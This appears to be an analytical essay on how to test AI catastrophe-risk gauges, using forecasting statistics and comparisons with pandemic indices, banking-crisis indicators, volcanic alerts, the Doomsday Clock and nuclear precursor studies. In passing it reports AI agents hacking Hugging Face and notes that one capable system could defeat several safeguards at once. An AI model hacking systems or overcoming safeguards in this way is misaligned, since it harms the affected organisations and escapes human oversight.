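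Large differences in risk show up sooner. Each quiet year is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, times as likely if the yearly risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 10%. After about 31 quiet years, the odds have shifted by a factor of 20 towards the 1% risk. Someone who began by considering the two risks equally likely would then give the 10% risk a probability of about 5%. The same shift from 2% towards 1% would take about 295 quiet years. A quiet decade or two could therefore count against the most pessimistic gauges, but not separate the moderate ones.

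Published forecasts for the next few years differ too little for one outcome to show which is more accurate. The Automated AI Risk Outlook gives a 0.47% chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030, and 0.3% is within the range that forecasting tournaments have produced. If no catastrophe happens, the odds in favor of the lower forecast rise by a factor of 0.997/0.9953, or 1.002. Starting from even odds, it would take about 1,750 independent questions of this kind, all without a catastrophe, to reach 20 to 1. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds in favor of the higher forecast would rise by a factor of only 1.57.

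The Outlook's 6% by 2050 and the human experts' 2% are further apart. If we treat them as answers to the same question, reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would still favour the experts by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04 (0.98/0.94), while a catastrophe by then would favour the Outlook by three to one.

Seismologists partly avoid this problem by dividing a region into thousands of cells and treating each as a separate test. Even so, they often can't tell which forecast is better. Serafini and colleagues compare a forecast of a 0.1% chance of an earthquake per cell with one a third as high, over 10,000 cells. The first implies about ten cells with an earthquake and the second about three. They prefer a forecast only if a 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. Under this rule, they choose the higher forecast if more than 12 cells have an earthquake and the lower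 if fewer than two do, while any count from two to 12 is inconclusive. Even if the higher forecast is exactly right, they will choose it only about 21% of the time. Forecasts of a global AI catastrophe can't be divided into separate regional tests in this way.

### Overlapping forecast periods

A publisher that issues readings often can appear to have far more data than it does. Suppose it gives a ten-year probability every January from 2027. By the end of 2056, the ten-year periods of 21 forecasts will have ended, but together they cover only three separate decades.

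If those 30 years are quiet, all 21 forecasts resolve as "no". If every forecast had been 50%, someone who treated them as independent would put the chance of this result at 0.5²¹, or about one in two million, and conclude that the gauge was badly wrong. But the 30 years contain only three separate decades, so the chance is 0.5³, or one in eight, which could be bad luck.

A catastrophe would cause the opposite error. If one happened in 2040, the ten forecasts from January 2031 to January 2040 would all resolve as "yes", although there had been only one event. Monthly forecasts would produce about 120 apparent successes from the same event.

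The simplest way to avoid counting the same year twice is to score only forecasts whose periods don't overlap, but this discards most of the readings. A better way is to convert each reading into a yearly hazard rate and score every calendar year once, using the last reading published before it began, so that revisions still count. The conversion assumes that the risk is spread evenly over the horizon, so a separate probability for each year, stated by the publisher, would be better still.

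Different questions can also overlap, even when each year is counted only once. One large cyberattack might settle ten questions about damage, deaths and new laws. An analyst who counts them as ten independent tests will be similarly overconfident.

### Extinction and the anthropic shadow

Proper scoring rules do not reward honest forecasts of extinction. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and announces p is scored only if humanity survives. The expected Brier penalty is then (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. The logarithmic score has the same problem, because its infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% would apply only after extinction, when no one could score the forecast.

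Some researchers think survival is poor evidence of safety. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people can only look back on histories that allowed them to exist, so estimates based on past frequencies would be too low for any kind of catastrophe that could have wiped them out.

In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Life survives a period if there is no eruption (probability 0.50) or if there is one and life survives it (0.05). Eruptions therefore occur in 0.05/0.55, or one in 11, of the periods that life survives. Survivors looking back would typically find eruptions in about 9% of periods, although the true rate is 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

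Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but not the conclusion. Survivors have two pieces of evidence, their survival and the number of eruptions they find, and Thomas thinks that Ćirković and colleagues neglect the first. Suppose the survivors of 11 periods find exactly one eruption and want to compare an eruption rate of 50% with a rate of one in 11:

- The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.55¹¹, or 0.14%, at the higher rate and 0.918¹¹, or 39%, at the lower one. Survival favours the lower rate by about 281 to 1.
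- Given survival, the chance of finding exactly one eruption is 38.6% at the higher rate and 9.9% at the lower one. This favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by 281/3.9, or 72 to 1.

An astronomer on Mars who watched the same 11 periods from safety would also get 72 to 1. Thomas mainly argues that someone on Earth with the same facts should reach the same conclusion, even though only the Martian could have lived to see a fatal eruption. He grants that this is disputable, since some theories count one's own existence as evidence about how many people there are. He also finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and colleagues are claiming.

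*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the two best-known theories of this kind to the Cold War. In its example, the chance that the Cold War ends in extinction is either 99% or 10%, and the two are equally likely at the outset. Under one theory, people reason as if they were a random observer from whichever world exists. The other gives extra weight to worlds with more observers. For someone alive after the Cold War, both theories give odds of 90 to 1 (0.90/0.01) in favour of the lower risk. They agree because every world with survivors has the same population in this example. They could disagree if the populations differed.

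The critics have the better argument, so quiet years count as evidence about the risk of extinction, by the same calculations as for other disasters. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) used about 200,000 years of human survival to estimate that the annual risk of extinction from natural causes is below about one in 14,000. Powerful AI has existed for only a few years, which is too short to set a useful limit on its risk, with or without an anthropic shadow.

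### Warnings that change the outcome

A gauge can also look wrong because people acted on its reading. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is about to have a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk, and prompt treatment halves that risk. About 20 patients then deteriorate instead of 40, so the model seems to have overstated the risk twofold, and more effective treatment would make it look even less accurate.

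A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. In another of their examples, a model gives a group of transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial lung for patients whose chance is above 10%. Without it, the patients in the group die. When engineers retrain the model on these deaths, its prediction for the group drops to 0%.

Sometimes no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid wave exceeds 50%. The wave always comes without distancing and never comes with it, so a forecast of 90% prevents the wave and a forecast of 10% lets it happen.

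More often, an accurate forecast exists, but ordinary scoring rules don't give it the best score. Suppose the risk is 30% if nobody gives a warning, and every ten percentage points of published risk prompt precautions that lower the actual risk by five points. Publishing 30% would reduce the risk to 15%. Publishing 20% would reduce it to exactly 20%, so 20% is the only accurate forecast, or fixed point. Yet the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.160 for publishing 20% and 0.149 for publishing 27.5%, which would reduce the true risk to about 16%. Exaggerating improves the score because the extra precautions make the event less likely, and less likely events are easier to predict.

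*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that special scores can bring the best-scoring answer close to a fixed point on yes-or-no questions if the forecast's influence is limited. This does not work in general for questions with more than two possible answers. In the paper's simulations, errors were often larger than 5 to 10%.

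As a remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each possible response. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it projects temperatures under several air pollution scenarios. An AI gauge could give one figure for a world in which governments require independent testing of new models and another for a world in which they don't. If governments react to the gauge by requiring the tests, the first figure can still be checked against what happens.

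This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it names. If a frightening figure also makes AI companies more careful on their own initiative, the problem comes back. Only one of the conditions comes true, so the other forecast goes unscored. Someone who wanted testing rules could claim a 60% risk without them while privately believing 30%, and if the claim persuaded the government to adopt the rules, nobody could check it against what happened.

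*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites an earlier proof that forecasters can have a reason to be honest if the decision-maker chooses at random and gives every option some chance. Governments are unlikely to choose AI regulation this way. The paper instead proposes having several forecasters compete for a fixed prize. A more predictable world helps all of them equally, so none gains by steering the decision.

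Experience from the pandemic shows that people can score conditional forecasts, though not very far ahead. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collected nearly 1.8 million projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths under stated assumptions about factors such as vaccination. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* explains how the Hub's evaluators separated errors caused by wrong assumptions from errors caused by a badly calibrated model. A projection whose assumptions were far off can also land close to the truth by accident. According to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until new variants invalidated them. A scenario for AI policy in 2050 would have to hold for more than 20 years.

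Boeken and colleagues mention shorter horizons as an alternative. Some Covid forecasters looked only a few weeks ahead so that governments would have little time to change the result. A quarterly forecast of AI incidents could work the same way, but it wouldn't help test warnings about slower dangers.

Balcarcel and colleagues prefer experiments. Researchers could randomly assign some hospitals to use a model and others to go without, then compare how the patients fare. This would show whether the model's warnings help, which matters more than whether its percentages were right. Researchers could test a gauge of AI incidents by sending its warnings to a random half of a large group of companies, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

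When experiments are impossible, analysts can try to estimate what would have happened without the warning. But *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart disease in New Zealand, points out that such estimates rest on assumptions nobody can verify.

The easiest precaution is to record what people did after each warning. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often doctors follow a model's advice. When patients recover, a poor score may be a sign of success if doctors usually followed the advice, but the model was probably wrong if they usually ignored it. Before the outcome is known, a gauge's publisher could likewise list the laws, delayed releases and new safeguards that followed each alarming reading. If the list is empty and the danger doesn't appear, the publisher can't credit the warning with preventing it.

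## How warning indicators in other fields did when tested

Some other fields have used warning indicators for decades, and the events they warn of happen often enough for researchers to check the indicators' accuracy. Pandemics, banking crises and volcanic eruptions have all tested such indicators, with mixed results. The Doomsday Clock has a longer record than any of the AI gauges, but the catastrophe it warns of has never happened, so people can only judge it by near misses.

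### The Global Health Security Index

In October 2019, about two months before China reported the first COVID-19 cases, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, a composite score from 0 to 100 of how well each of 195 countries can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Its makers used public information to answer 140 questions about each country. The average score was 40.2, and the United States came first with 83.5.

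If the score measures protection, countries with higher scores should have lost fewer people to COVID-19. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) compared the scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. They found a correlation of +0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and +1 or −1 means a perfect one, so countries with higher scores tended to report somewhat more deaths. After allowing for other differences between countries, they found no clear effect of the score, while each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with about 10% more deaths.

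They also checked how quickly countries found their first case. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. The speed depended mostly on how many infected air passengers a country was likely to receive, and the index explained little beyond that. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similarly negative conclusion about OECD members, most of which are rich.

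These early comparisons had two serious weaknesses. One was age, because COVID-19 is much more dangerous to old people and rich countries have more of them. Suppose the disease kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else. We would then expect 2,400 deaths per million in a country where 20% of people are over 65, and 975 in one where 5% are. If the actual figures are 2,000 in the older country and 1,500 in the younger one, the older country has the higher death rate, but its rate is 17% lower than expected, while the younger country's is 54% higher.

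The other weakness was under-reporting. Countries that test few people and rarely establish the cause of death report few COVID-19 deaths, and these countries tend to have low scores. Researchers who examined bodies in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's figure by the deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, instead followed the major EU countries and the United Kingdom over time. In both cases the correlation changed sign:

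| Comparison | Deaths | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Reported, to July 2020 | +0.31 |
| Goldschmidt | Reported, early in the pandemic | +0.52 |
| Goldschmidt | Reported, to July 2021 | −0.55 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess, 2020 and 2021 | +0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | The same, corrected for age | −0.39 |

This evidence for the index is fragile. A correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between countries (0.39²). Ledesma and colleagues took their excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they instead used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist and allowed for income, the link disappeared. For countries that score below 40, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's. Few of these countries have reliable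 death records, so all three sets of estimates depend heavily on statistical models. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two sets rely too much on officially reported deaths. They may be right, but three of the paper's eight authors work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's publishers.

The index's "risk environment" category, which covers such things as government effectiveness and inequality, did better than the index as a whole. Its correlation with age-corrected deaths was −0.59, and it was the only category whose link to deaths held with all three sets of estimates. The United States ranked first overall, but among 57 high-income countries it ranked only 30th in this category and had the 41st-lowest age-corrected death toll.

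Ledesma and colleagues add that the index was only meant to list countries' resources and plans, not to predict how they would respond in a crisis. IMD defends its clock in much the same way. But such a list is of little use if countries with more resources and plans don't suffer less.

Comparisons of AI companies' safety scores with recorded incidents face the under-reporting problem, because a company that watches its agents closely will find more misbehaviour. An outside team should therefore measure incidents the same way at every company, as Transluce did when it sampled real coding sessions. The team should also choose the outcome data and the corrections before seeing the results. In the COVID-19 studies, defensible choices led to opposite conclusions, and researchers who choose afterwards can easily end up with the answer they hoped for.

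### Early warnings of banking crises

Economists often test indicators of banking crises with the signals approach. They choose a threshold and count the hits and false alarms, as with a ROC curve.

One of the most widely used indicators is the credit-to-GDP gap. It is private borrowing as a percentage of national income, minus that percentage's long-run trend, so a gap of 9 means borrowing is 9 percentage points above trend. The reasoning is that banks lend too freely in a boom and then suffer when borrowers can't repay. The trend at each date uses only data up to that date, because officials at the time could not have had later data.

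The most useful test is in *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, by Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It shows that an indicator can be good at one horizon and useless at another. The paper scores indicators by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The credit-to-GDP gap scored 0.80 one quarter before a crisis and 0.77 three years before. The share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt did slightly better just before a crisis (0.84) but worse three years ahead (0.69). Property prices scored 0.72 two years ahead but only 0.43 in the last quarter, because by then they had often stopped rising.

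Aldasoro and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest ratio of false alarms to correct ones among those that caught at least two-thirds of crises. For the credit gap, the best threshold was 9. It caught 80% of 30 crises in 42 economies, mostly since 1980, with false alarms in about 21% of quiet periods. In the United Kingdom, the gap exceeded 9 before the crises of 1991 and 2007, but also at times when no crisis followed. A threshold above 11.5 would have produced fewer false alarms but missed the 2007 crisis.

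An indicator that catches 80% of crises can still give many false alarms. As a rule of thumb, Aldasoro and colleagues put the chance of a crisis after an alarm at around 50%. That chance depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose an AI catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening in the next three years, and an alarm for it had the same 80% hit rate and 20.6% false alarm rate. The alarm would sound and a catastrophe would follow in 0.8% of all cases (0.80 × 0.01). It would sound with no catastrophe to follow in about 20.4% (0.206 × 0.99), so only about 4% of alarms would be right.

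The test counted an alarm as false if no crisis came within three years, but the credit gap tends to rise above its threshold five to seven years before a crisis, so some of the false alarms were only early. AI gauges could have the same problem, since someone can be right about a danger but wrong by several years about its date. A publisher who states in advance how many years a warning covers can't extend that period later to avoid counting a failure, though too short a period may make a good indicator look bad.

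The 30 crises also helped determine the thresholds, so the results may overstate how well the indicators work. Kauko and Tölö (2019), in *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, studied almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that a much more flexible trend than the standard one would have given the best warnings.

The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test. In *Predicting Crises, Part II*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) asked only which countries would suffer most, not when the crisis would come. They estimated its severity in 107 countries from economic growth, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings. They then tested 65 possible causes as predictors of that severity, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including property prices and the quality of bank regulation.

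Of the 65 candidate indicators, only the earlier rise in a country's stock market was a robust predictor. A few others, such as large current account deficits, showed some link, and the evidence for credit growth was weaker still. These partial successes mean little, because about three of 65 candidates would pass the usual 5% significance test by luck alone. Rose and Spiegel's later update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), still found few clear and reliable indicators.

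The BIS economists reported fairly good warnings and Rose and Spiegel found almost none, partly because they asked different questions. The BIS economists tested whether indicators could predict a banking crisis, while Rose and Spiegel tested whether they could predict how badly each economy would suffer. The BIS economists also left out crises that they judged countries had imported from abroad, such as Switzerland's in 2008. Rose and Spiegel kept every country in, whatever the origin of its troubles. One of their explanations for finding so few warnings is that the shock began in the United States and spread regardless of how sound other countries' finances were.

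The credit gap is therefore better evidence that people can foresee home-grown crises than that they can foresee global ones. The AI catastrophes the gauges cover would probably be more like global crises. If a widely used model failed or escaped control, a country's own laws and safety record might make little difference to how much it suffered.

### Volcanic alert levels

Volcano observatories use colours or numbers to tell the public how active a volcano is, from normal to erupting or about to erupt. The level usually depends on the judgement of a few experts, as it does with an AI clock. But volcanoes erupt often enough for researchers to check how good that judgement is.

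A team of volcanologists compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They traced the level from 30 days before each eruption until its end, and found five patterns:

| Change in the alert level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No increase at all | 75 | 39% |
| First increase after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
| Increase, then a decrease before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
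| Increase before the eruption, but not to high alert | 28 | 14% |
| Stepwise increase to high alert before the eruption | 10 | 5% |

Even if both of the last two patterns count as successes, observatories gave adequate warning of only 38 eruptions, or just under 20%.

Observatories also raised the level without an eruption in a third of all alerts, which implies about 59 cases. The volcanologists counted these as appropriate because the volcanoes had been restless, which brought the share of appropriate alerts to 55%. People who had evacuated might call them false alarms, and counting them as failures lowers that share to about 21%. AI gauges are open to the same dispute, because a publisher can always say that the danger was real even though nothing happened.

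An observatory that raises its alert level more readily will miss fewer eruptions but cause more needless disruption. Suppose a lower threshold would catch ten more eruptions and add 30 unnecessary evacuations. The change is worthwhile if missing an eruption does more than three times as much harm as a needless evacuation, provided people still obey the next warning. Missed and late alerts outnumbered premature ones by 151 to five, so the volcanologists urged observatories to raise the level more freely. That advice seems sound where many people live nearby, but the data can't show how low the threshold should be. Nobody had recorded the periods of unrest in which the level stayed low and no eruption followed, so the team couldn't calculate a false alarm rate or draw a ROC curve.

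Volcano observatories successfully warned of 14% of eruptions where they had basic monitoring, typically one or two seismometers near the volcano, and 43% where they had three or four seismometers and other equipment. They also did better with large eruptions, which tend to give longer and stronger signs, than with small bursts of steam and ash, which may give none. A five-level scale for AI risk would add little by itself. The people running it would need something comparable to the seismometers, such as regular access to models that companies have not yet released, and they might still get no warning of sudden failures.

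Alert levels can also reflect decisions about evacuation, not only the hazard. In 2013, Indonesian volcanologists kept the alert for Mount Sinabung below its highest level even when ash columns reached 7 to 10 kilometres, because the ash posed little risk to people on the ground. They waited until a collapse of the lava dome seemed likely, so that evacuations would match the danger. This was reasonable as advice to residents, but it makes the alert level harder to score as a forecast. The publisher of an AI gauge could avoid this problem by giving the probability of an event separately from any recommendation.

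### The Doomsday Clock

Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. The Doomsday Clock appeared on its cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. Its artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose that position mainly because it looked good.

The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the Doomsday Clock's hand until his death in 1973, based on conversations with scientists and policy experts around the world. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, a board of 18 experts now sets the time. They consult a second board, which includes eight Nobel laureates, but publish no formula.

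After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, Rabinowitch moved the Doomsday Clock to three minutes to midnight. According to TRANSCEND, it reached two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested thermonuclear weapons, and 17 minutes, its furthest from midnight, in 1991, when they signed a treaty to cut their arsenals. By 2022 the clock had moved 24 times, including eight times away from midnight, according to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. In January 2026 the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

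Unlike IMD's clock, then, this one has moved in both directions, which makes it more informative to compare with events. There has been no nuclear war since 1947, but there have been several moments when one seemed possible:

| Date | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | 7 minutes |
| October 1973 | US forces go on alert during the Arab–Israeli war | 12 minutes |
| Autumn 1983 | False alarm of a US missile attack, then Soviet fears about a NATO exercise | 4 minutes |
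| January 1995 | Russian radar operators mistake a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile | 17 minutes |

During these events, the hand was closer to midnight than its starting position only in 1983. Four events are too few for a proper test, and historians could choose others or disagree about how dangerous these were. Still, they give no sign that the Clock shows greater danger before a crisis.

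The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case. In 1960 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had moved the Doomsday Clock back from two minutes to midnight to seven. Its timeline explains that the superpowers were trying to avoid direct confrontation and that scientists from both sides were meeting. The Clock stayed at seven minutes during the 1962 crisis, when the world probably came closer to nuclear war than it ever had. The psychologist Steven Pinker has criticized the Clock as inconsistent because it was further from midnight in 1962 than in 2007, a much calmer year, when it stood at five minutes.

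The Bulletin says, in an explanation reprinted by Middle East Transparent, that too little was known during the crisis about the standoff or how it would end. That is a fair reason for not moving the hand then. Afterwards the two governments set up a direct telephone line and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, and in 1963 the Bulletin moved the hand back to 12 minutes to midnight. This move is defensible too, because a near miss can frighten governments into reducing the risk. But the explanation doesn't account for the Clock's reassuring reading before the crisis. It also means the Clock can't show dangers that come and go within weeks, and a nuclear war could easily begin in that time.

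The Bulletin also says that it does not forecast. It compares itself to a doctor who makes a diagnosis from test results and symptoms. The comparison is helpful, but the Bulletin's diagnoses still need validation. Doctors' diagnoses can be tested by checking whether patients they consider gravely ill die more often than patients they consider healthy. The Bulletin assesses only one world, so its diagnoses can't be tested this way.

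More fundamentally, midnight no longer means what it did when the Clock began as a warning about nuclear weapons. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists climate change, AI and disinformation as well as expiring nuclear treaties among the reasons for the latest move. Because the two minutes of 1953 and the 85 seconds of 2026 cover different dangers, comparing them can't show whether nuclear war is more likely now than it was then. The Clock also has little room left to move toward midnight. The hand moved seven minutes in 1991 and four seconds in 2026, and it's hard to believe that any group of experts can judge the state of the world that finely.

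The best defence of the Doomsday Clock is that it may well get people to talk about dangers they would rather ignore. Its long survival suggests that journalists and readers find it useful, at least as a symbol.

IMD's AI Safety Clock copies the format of the Doomsday Clock and has some of the same problems. IMD did not move the clock's hand after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The team may have good reasons, but it has not published them, whereas the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists explained why it did not move the Doomsday Clock during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

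### Units, definitions and archives

Researchers could test the health index, the banking indicators and the volcanic alerts because each covered many countries or many repeated events. AI offers fewer cases so far. If a safety score had a true correlation of −0.39 with harm, the same as the health index had with age-corrected deaths, a researcher would need about 50 independent cases for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. Gray Swan's tracker covers 20 models, and with that many, any correlation weaker than about 0.44 could easily be chance. For the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades, the threshold is about 0.67. Models from the same company are also likely to share faults, so the tracker's 20 models provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones would.

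The definition of the outcome has to stay fixed, and it helps if the result holds under slightly different definitions. The volcanologists checked this by moving the start of 40 of the larger eruptions later, to the day when fresh magma had clearly reached the surface, and only one eruption changed category. In the COVID-19 studies, by contrast, whether the index worked depended on the choice of death estimates. Someone scoring an AI gauge could run the same check by counting incidents under two or three reasonable definitions.

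Testing a gauge also requires unaltered records of its old readings. The volcanologists had to drop a third of their 291 eruptions, mostly because the records of alert levels were incomplete. Ledesma and colleagues used the health index's 2021 edition for their main analysis, and its makers might have learned from the pandemic by then. But they were able to repeat the analysis with the 2019 edition and got nearly identical results. An AI gauge's publisher should keep every reading with its date, inputs and method, including when the team met and left the figure unchanged. Outsiders need those records to count how often the publisher was right not to raise an alarm.

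## Testing on smaller and nearer events

AI has caused no catastrophe that researchers could use to test a gauge, as they used COVID-19 to test the health index. Jackson and colleagues, who published the results of a workshop with 22 experts in September 2026, describe this as a dilemma, because people can show that a risk model is accurate only by comparing it with the outcomes they built it to help prevent.

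The workshop didn't resolve this, but it suggested checking a model's internal quality and validating its components one at a time as partial answers. People in other fields have also learned from events that are smaller than the disaster they fear, or that come earlier on the path to it.

### Internal checks and single components

Internal checks don't require observed outcomes. For example, sensitivity analysis can show that an error in a doubtful input would hardly change the result.

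Another check uses Shapley values, which divide a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their success rate, so that yearly damage rises from $100 million to $600 million. If the analyst adds the extra attackers first, they account for $100 million and the higher success rate accounts for $400 million. In the opposite order, the success rate accounts for $200 million and the attackers for $300 million. The Shapley values are the averages over both orders, $200 million for the attackers and $300 million for the success rate. If estimates from a second group of experts produce the same ranking of inputs, the model is at least stable.

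These checks can expose a bad model, but a model that passes them may still be wrong. If both groups had started from a baseline ten times too high, every Shapley value would be ten times too high and the ranking would be the same.

Researchers can test a component of a risk model against some real evidence. For example, they can run a randomised trial of how much AI helps novice hackers, then compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. Past attacks are a less reliable check, because sources differ widely on how much damage the attacks did. Attacks in which AI played no part are also getting harder to find. Jackson and colleagues expect that trials with recruited participants may become the only way to measure what AI adds.

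They also recommend keeping a list of the model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident the modellers are in it. The modellers would update the model when something undermines an assumption, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, as well as on fixed dates.

### Precursors to nuclear accidents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied near misses systematically since 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. It looks for precursors, meaning smaller events or partial failures on the causal path to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down.

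The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. The law requires nuclear plants to report certain failures. Analysts screen the reports, enter the serious ones into a risk model of the plant, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event generally counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

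In 1975, an engineer at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems. The NRC estimates that the fire had a 40% chance of causing core damage. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, a power failure in the instruments misled the operators, and the NRC estimates a 30% chance of core damage for that event.

Such figures allow a rough test of the method. If 100 near misses each had a 1% chance of ending in core damage, we would expect about one accident. The probabilities of all the significant precursors that the NRC lists for 1969 to 1979 add up to 1.0. The list leaves out Three Mile Island, which was the only core-damage accident among the plants in those years.

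The match is encouraging but weak, because a single accident is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any expected number from 0.03 to 5.6. The analysts also did their calculations after Three Mile Island, partly using failure rates from the same years.

The programme's records also show why counting near misses is not enough. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco make up 70% of the total risk for 1969 to 1979. In the decade to 2024, two of 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the risk, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The count can even rise while the risk falls. Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that analysts found 169 precursors in the 11 years to 1979 and 58 in the next two years. Yet the estimated risk of severe core damage fell from 0.23% to 0.016% per reactor per year, because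 the later events were less serious.

A precursor can reveal the path to an accident even if it seems unlikely to lead to one. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC puts the chance of that event leading to an accident at only 0.1%, but 18 months later, before the precursor programme existed, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island.

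Sattison warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's reports, because the NRC repeatedly changed its selection rules and risk models. The NRC considers the long-term decline in significant precursors real. Its list contains more than 50 since 1969, only four of them after 1986. But it concedes that the simpler calculations it used until 1992 may have exaggerated some of the early risks.

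A similar programme for AI would face bigger obstacles. Sattison notes that the NRC keeps inspectors permanently at every plant, so operators can hardly hide a failure. AI has some reporting rules, such as those in New York's RAISE Act, but no comparable inspection system. AI also lacks the equivalent of a plant's risk model, so when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, nobody could calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also fail. Sattison treats an event that doesn't fit the model as a sign that the model may be incomplete, so even an AI incident whose probability can't be calculated can be useful.

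### Calculated and observed accident rates

Nuclear engineers also combine the failure rates of a reactor's parts to calculate how often its design is expected to suffer core damage. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International, cites two manufacturers' figures. Areva calculated one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR, and Westinghouse calculated about one per two million for its AP1000.

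By one count, the world's reactors had eight core-damage accidents in just over 15,000 years of reactor operation, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. If Areva's rate had applied to all those reactors, the chance of even one such accident in that time would have been below 1%.

Critics made comparisons like this after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, and also complained that the calculations had failed to predict what happened there. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) recount in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that an NRC commissioner thought the comparisons were oversimplified and the complaint about prediction reflected a misunderstanding of what such models are for.

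The commissioner had a point about the comparison, because the makers' figures are for new designs and most of the accidents happened in much older reactors. The accidents can also be counted differently, since one tsunami damaged three reactors at Fukushima. Counting those three as one accident would lower the total from eight to six, but the observed rate would still be about 640 times Areva's figure. The difference in design matters much more, and its effect can't be measured from the record. To confirm Areva's figure at 95% confidence, EPRs would have to run for about 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, which would take 400 of them 12,000 years.

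Fukushima also shows that a model can be wrong even when its estimate for each component is right. Suppose a plant has three backup systems, each of which fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance that a flood has disabled all three when the plant needs them, the chance of losing them all rises to about 101 in a million. Engineers could test each system thousands of times in dry conditions, confirm the 1% failure rate, and still underestimate the danger a hundredfold. An AI risk model whose steps have all passed separate trials could be wrong in the same way if one capable system can defeat several safeguards at once.

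### Extrapolating from a severity ladder

Another approach is to count harms of different sizes and extend the pattern to larger ones. This produces a severity ladder, a series of thresholds with the yearly frequency of events at or above each one. For AI, $1 billion of damage is a natural lowest threshold because California's law on advanced AI uses that amount, or more than 50 deaths, to define catastrophic risk.

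The frequencies of many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, at least over part of their range:

frequency of events of at least x = frequency of events of at least x₀ × (x₀/x)^α

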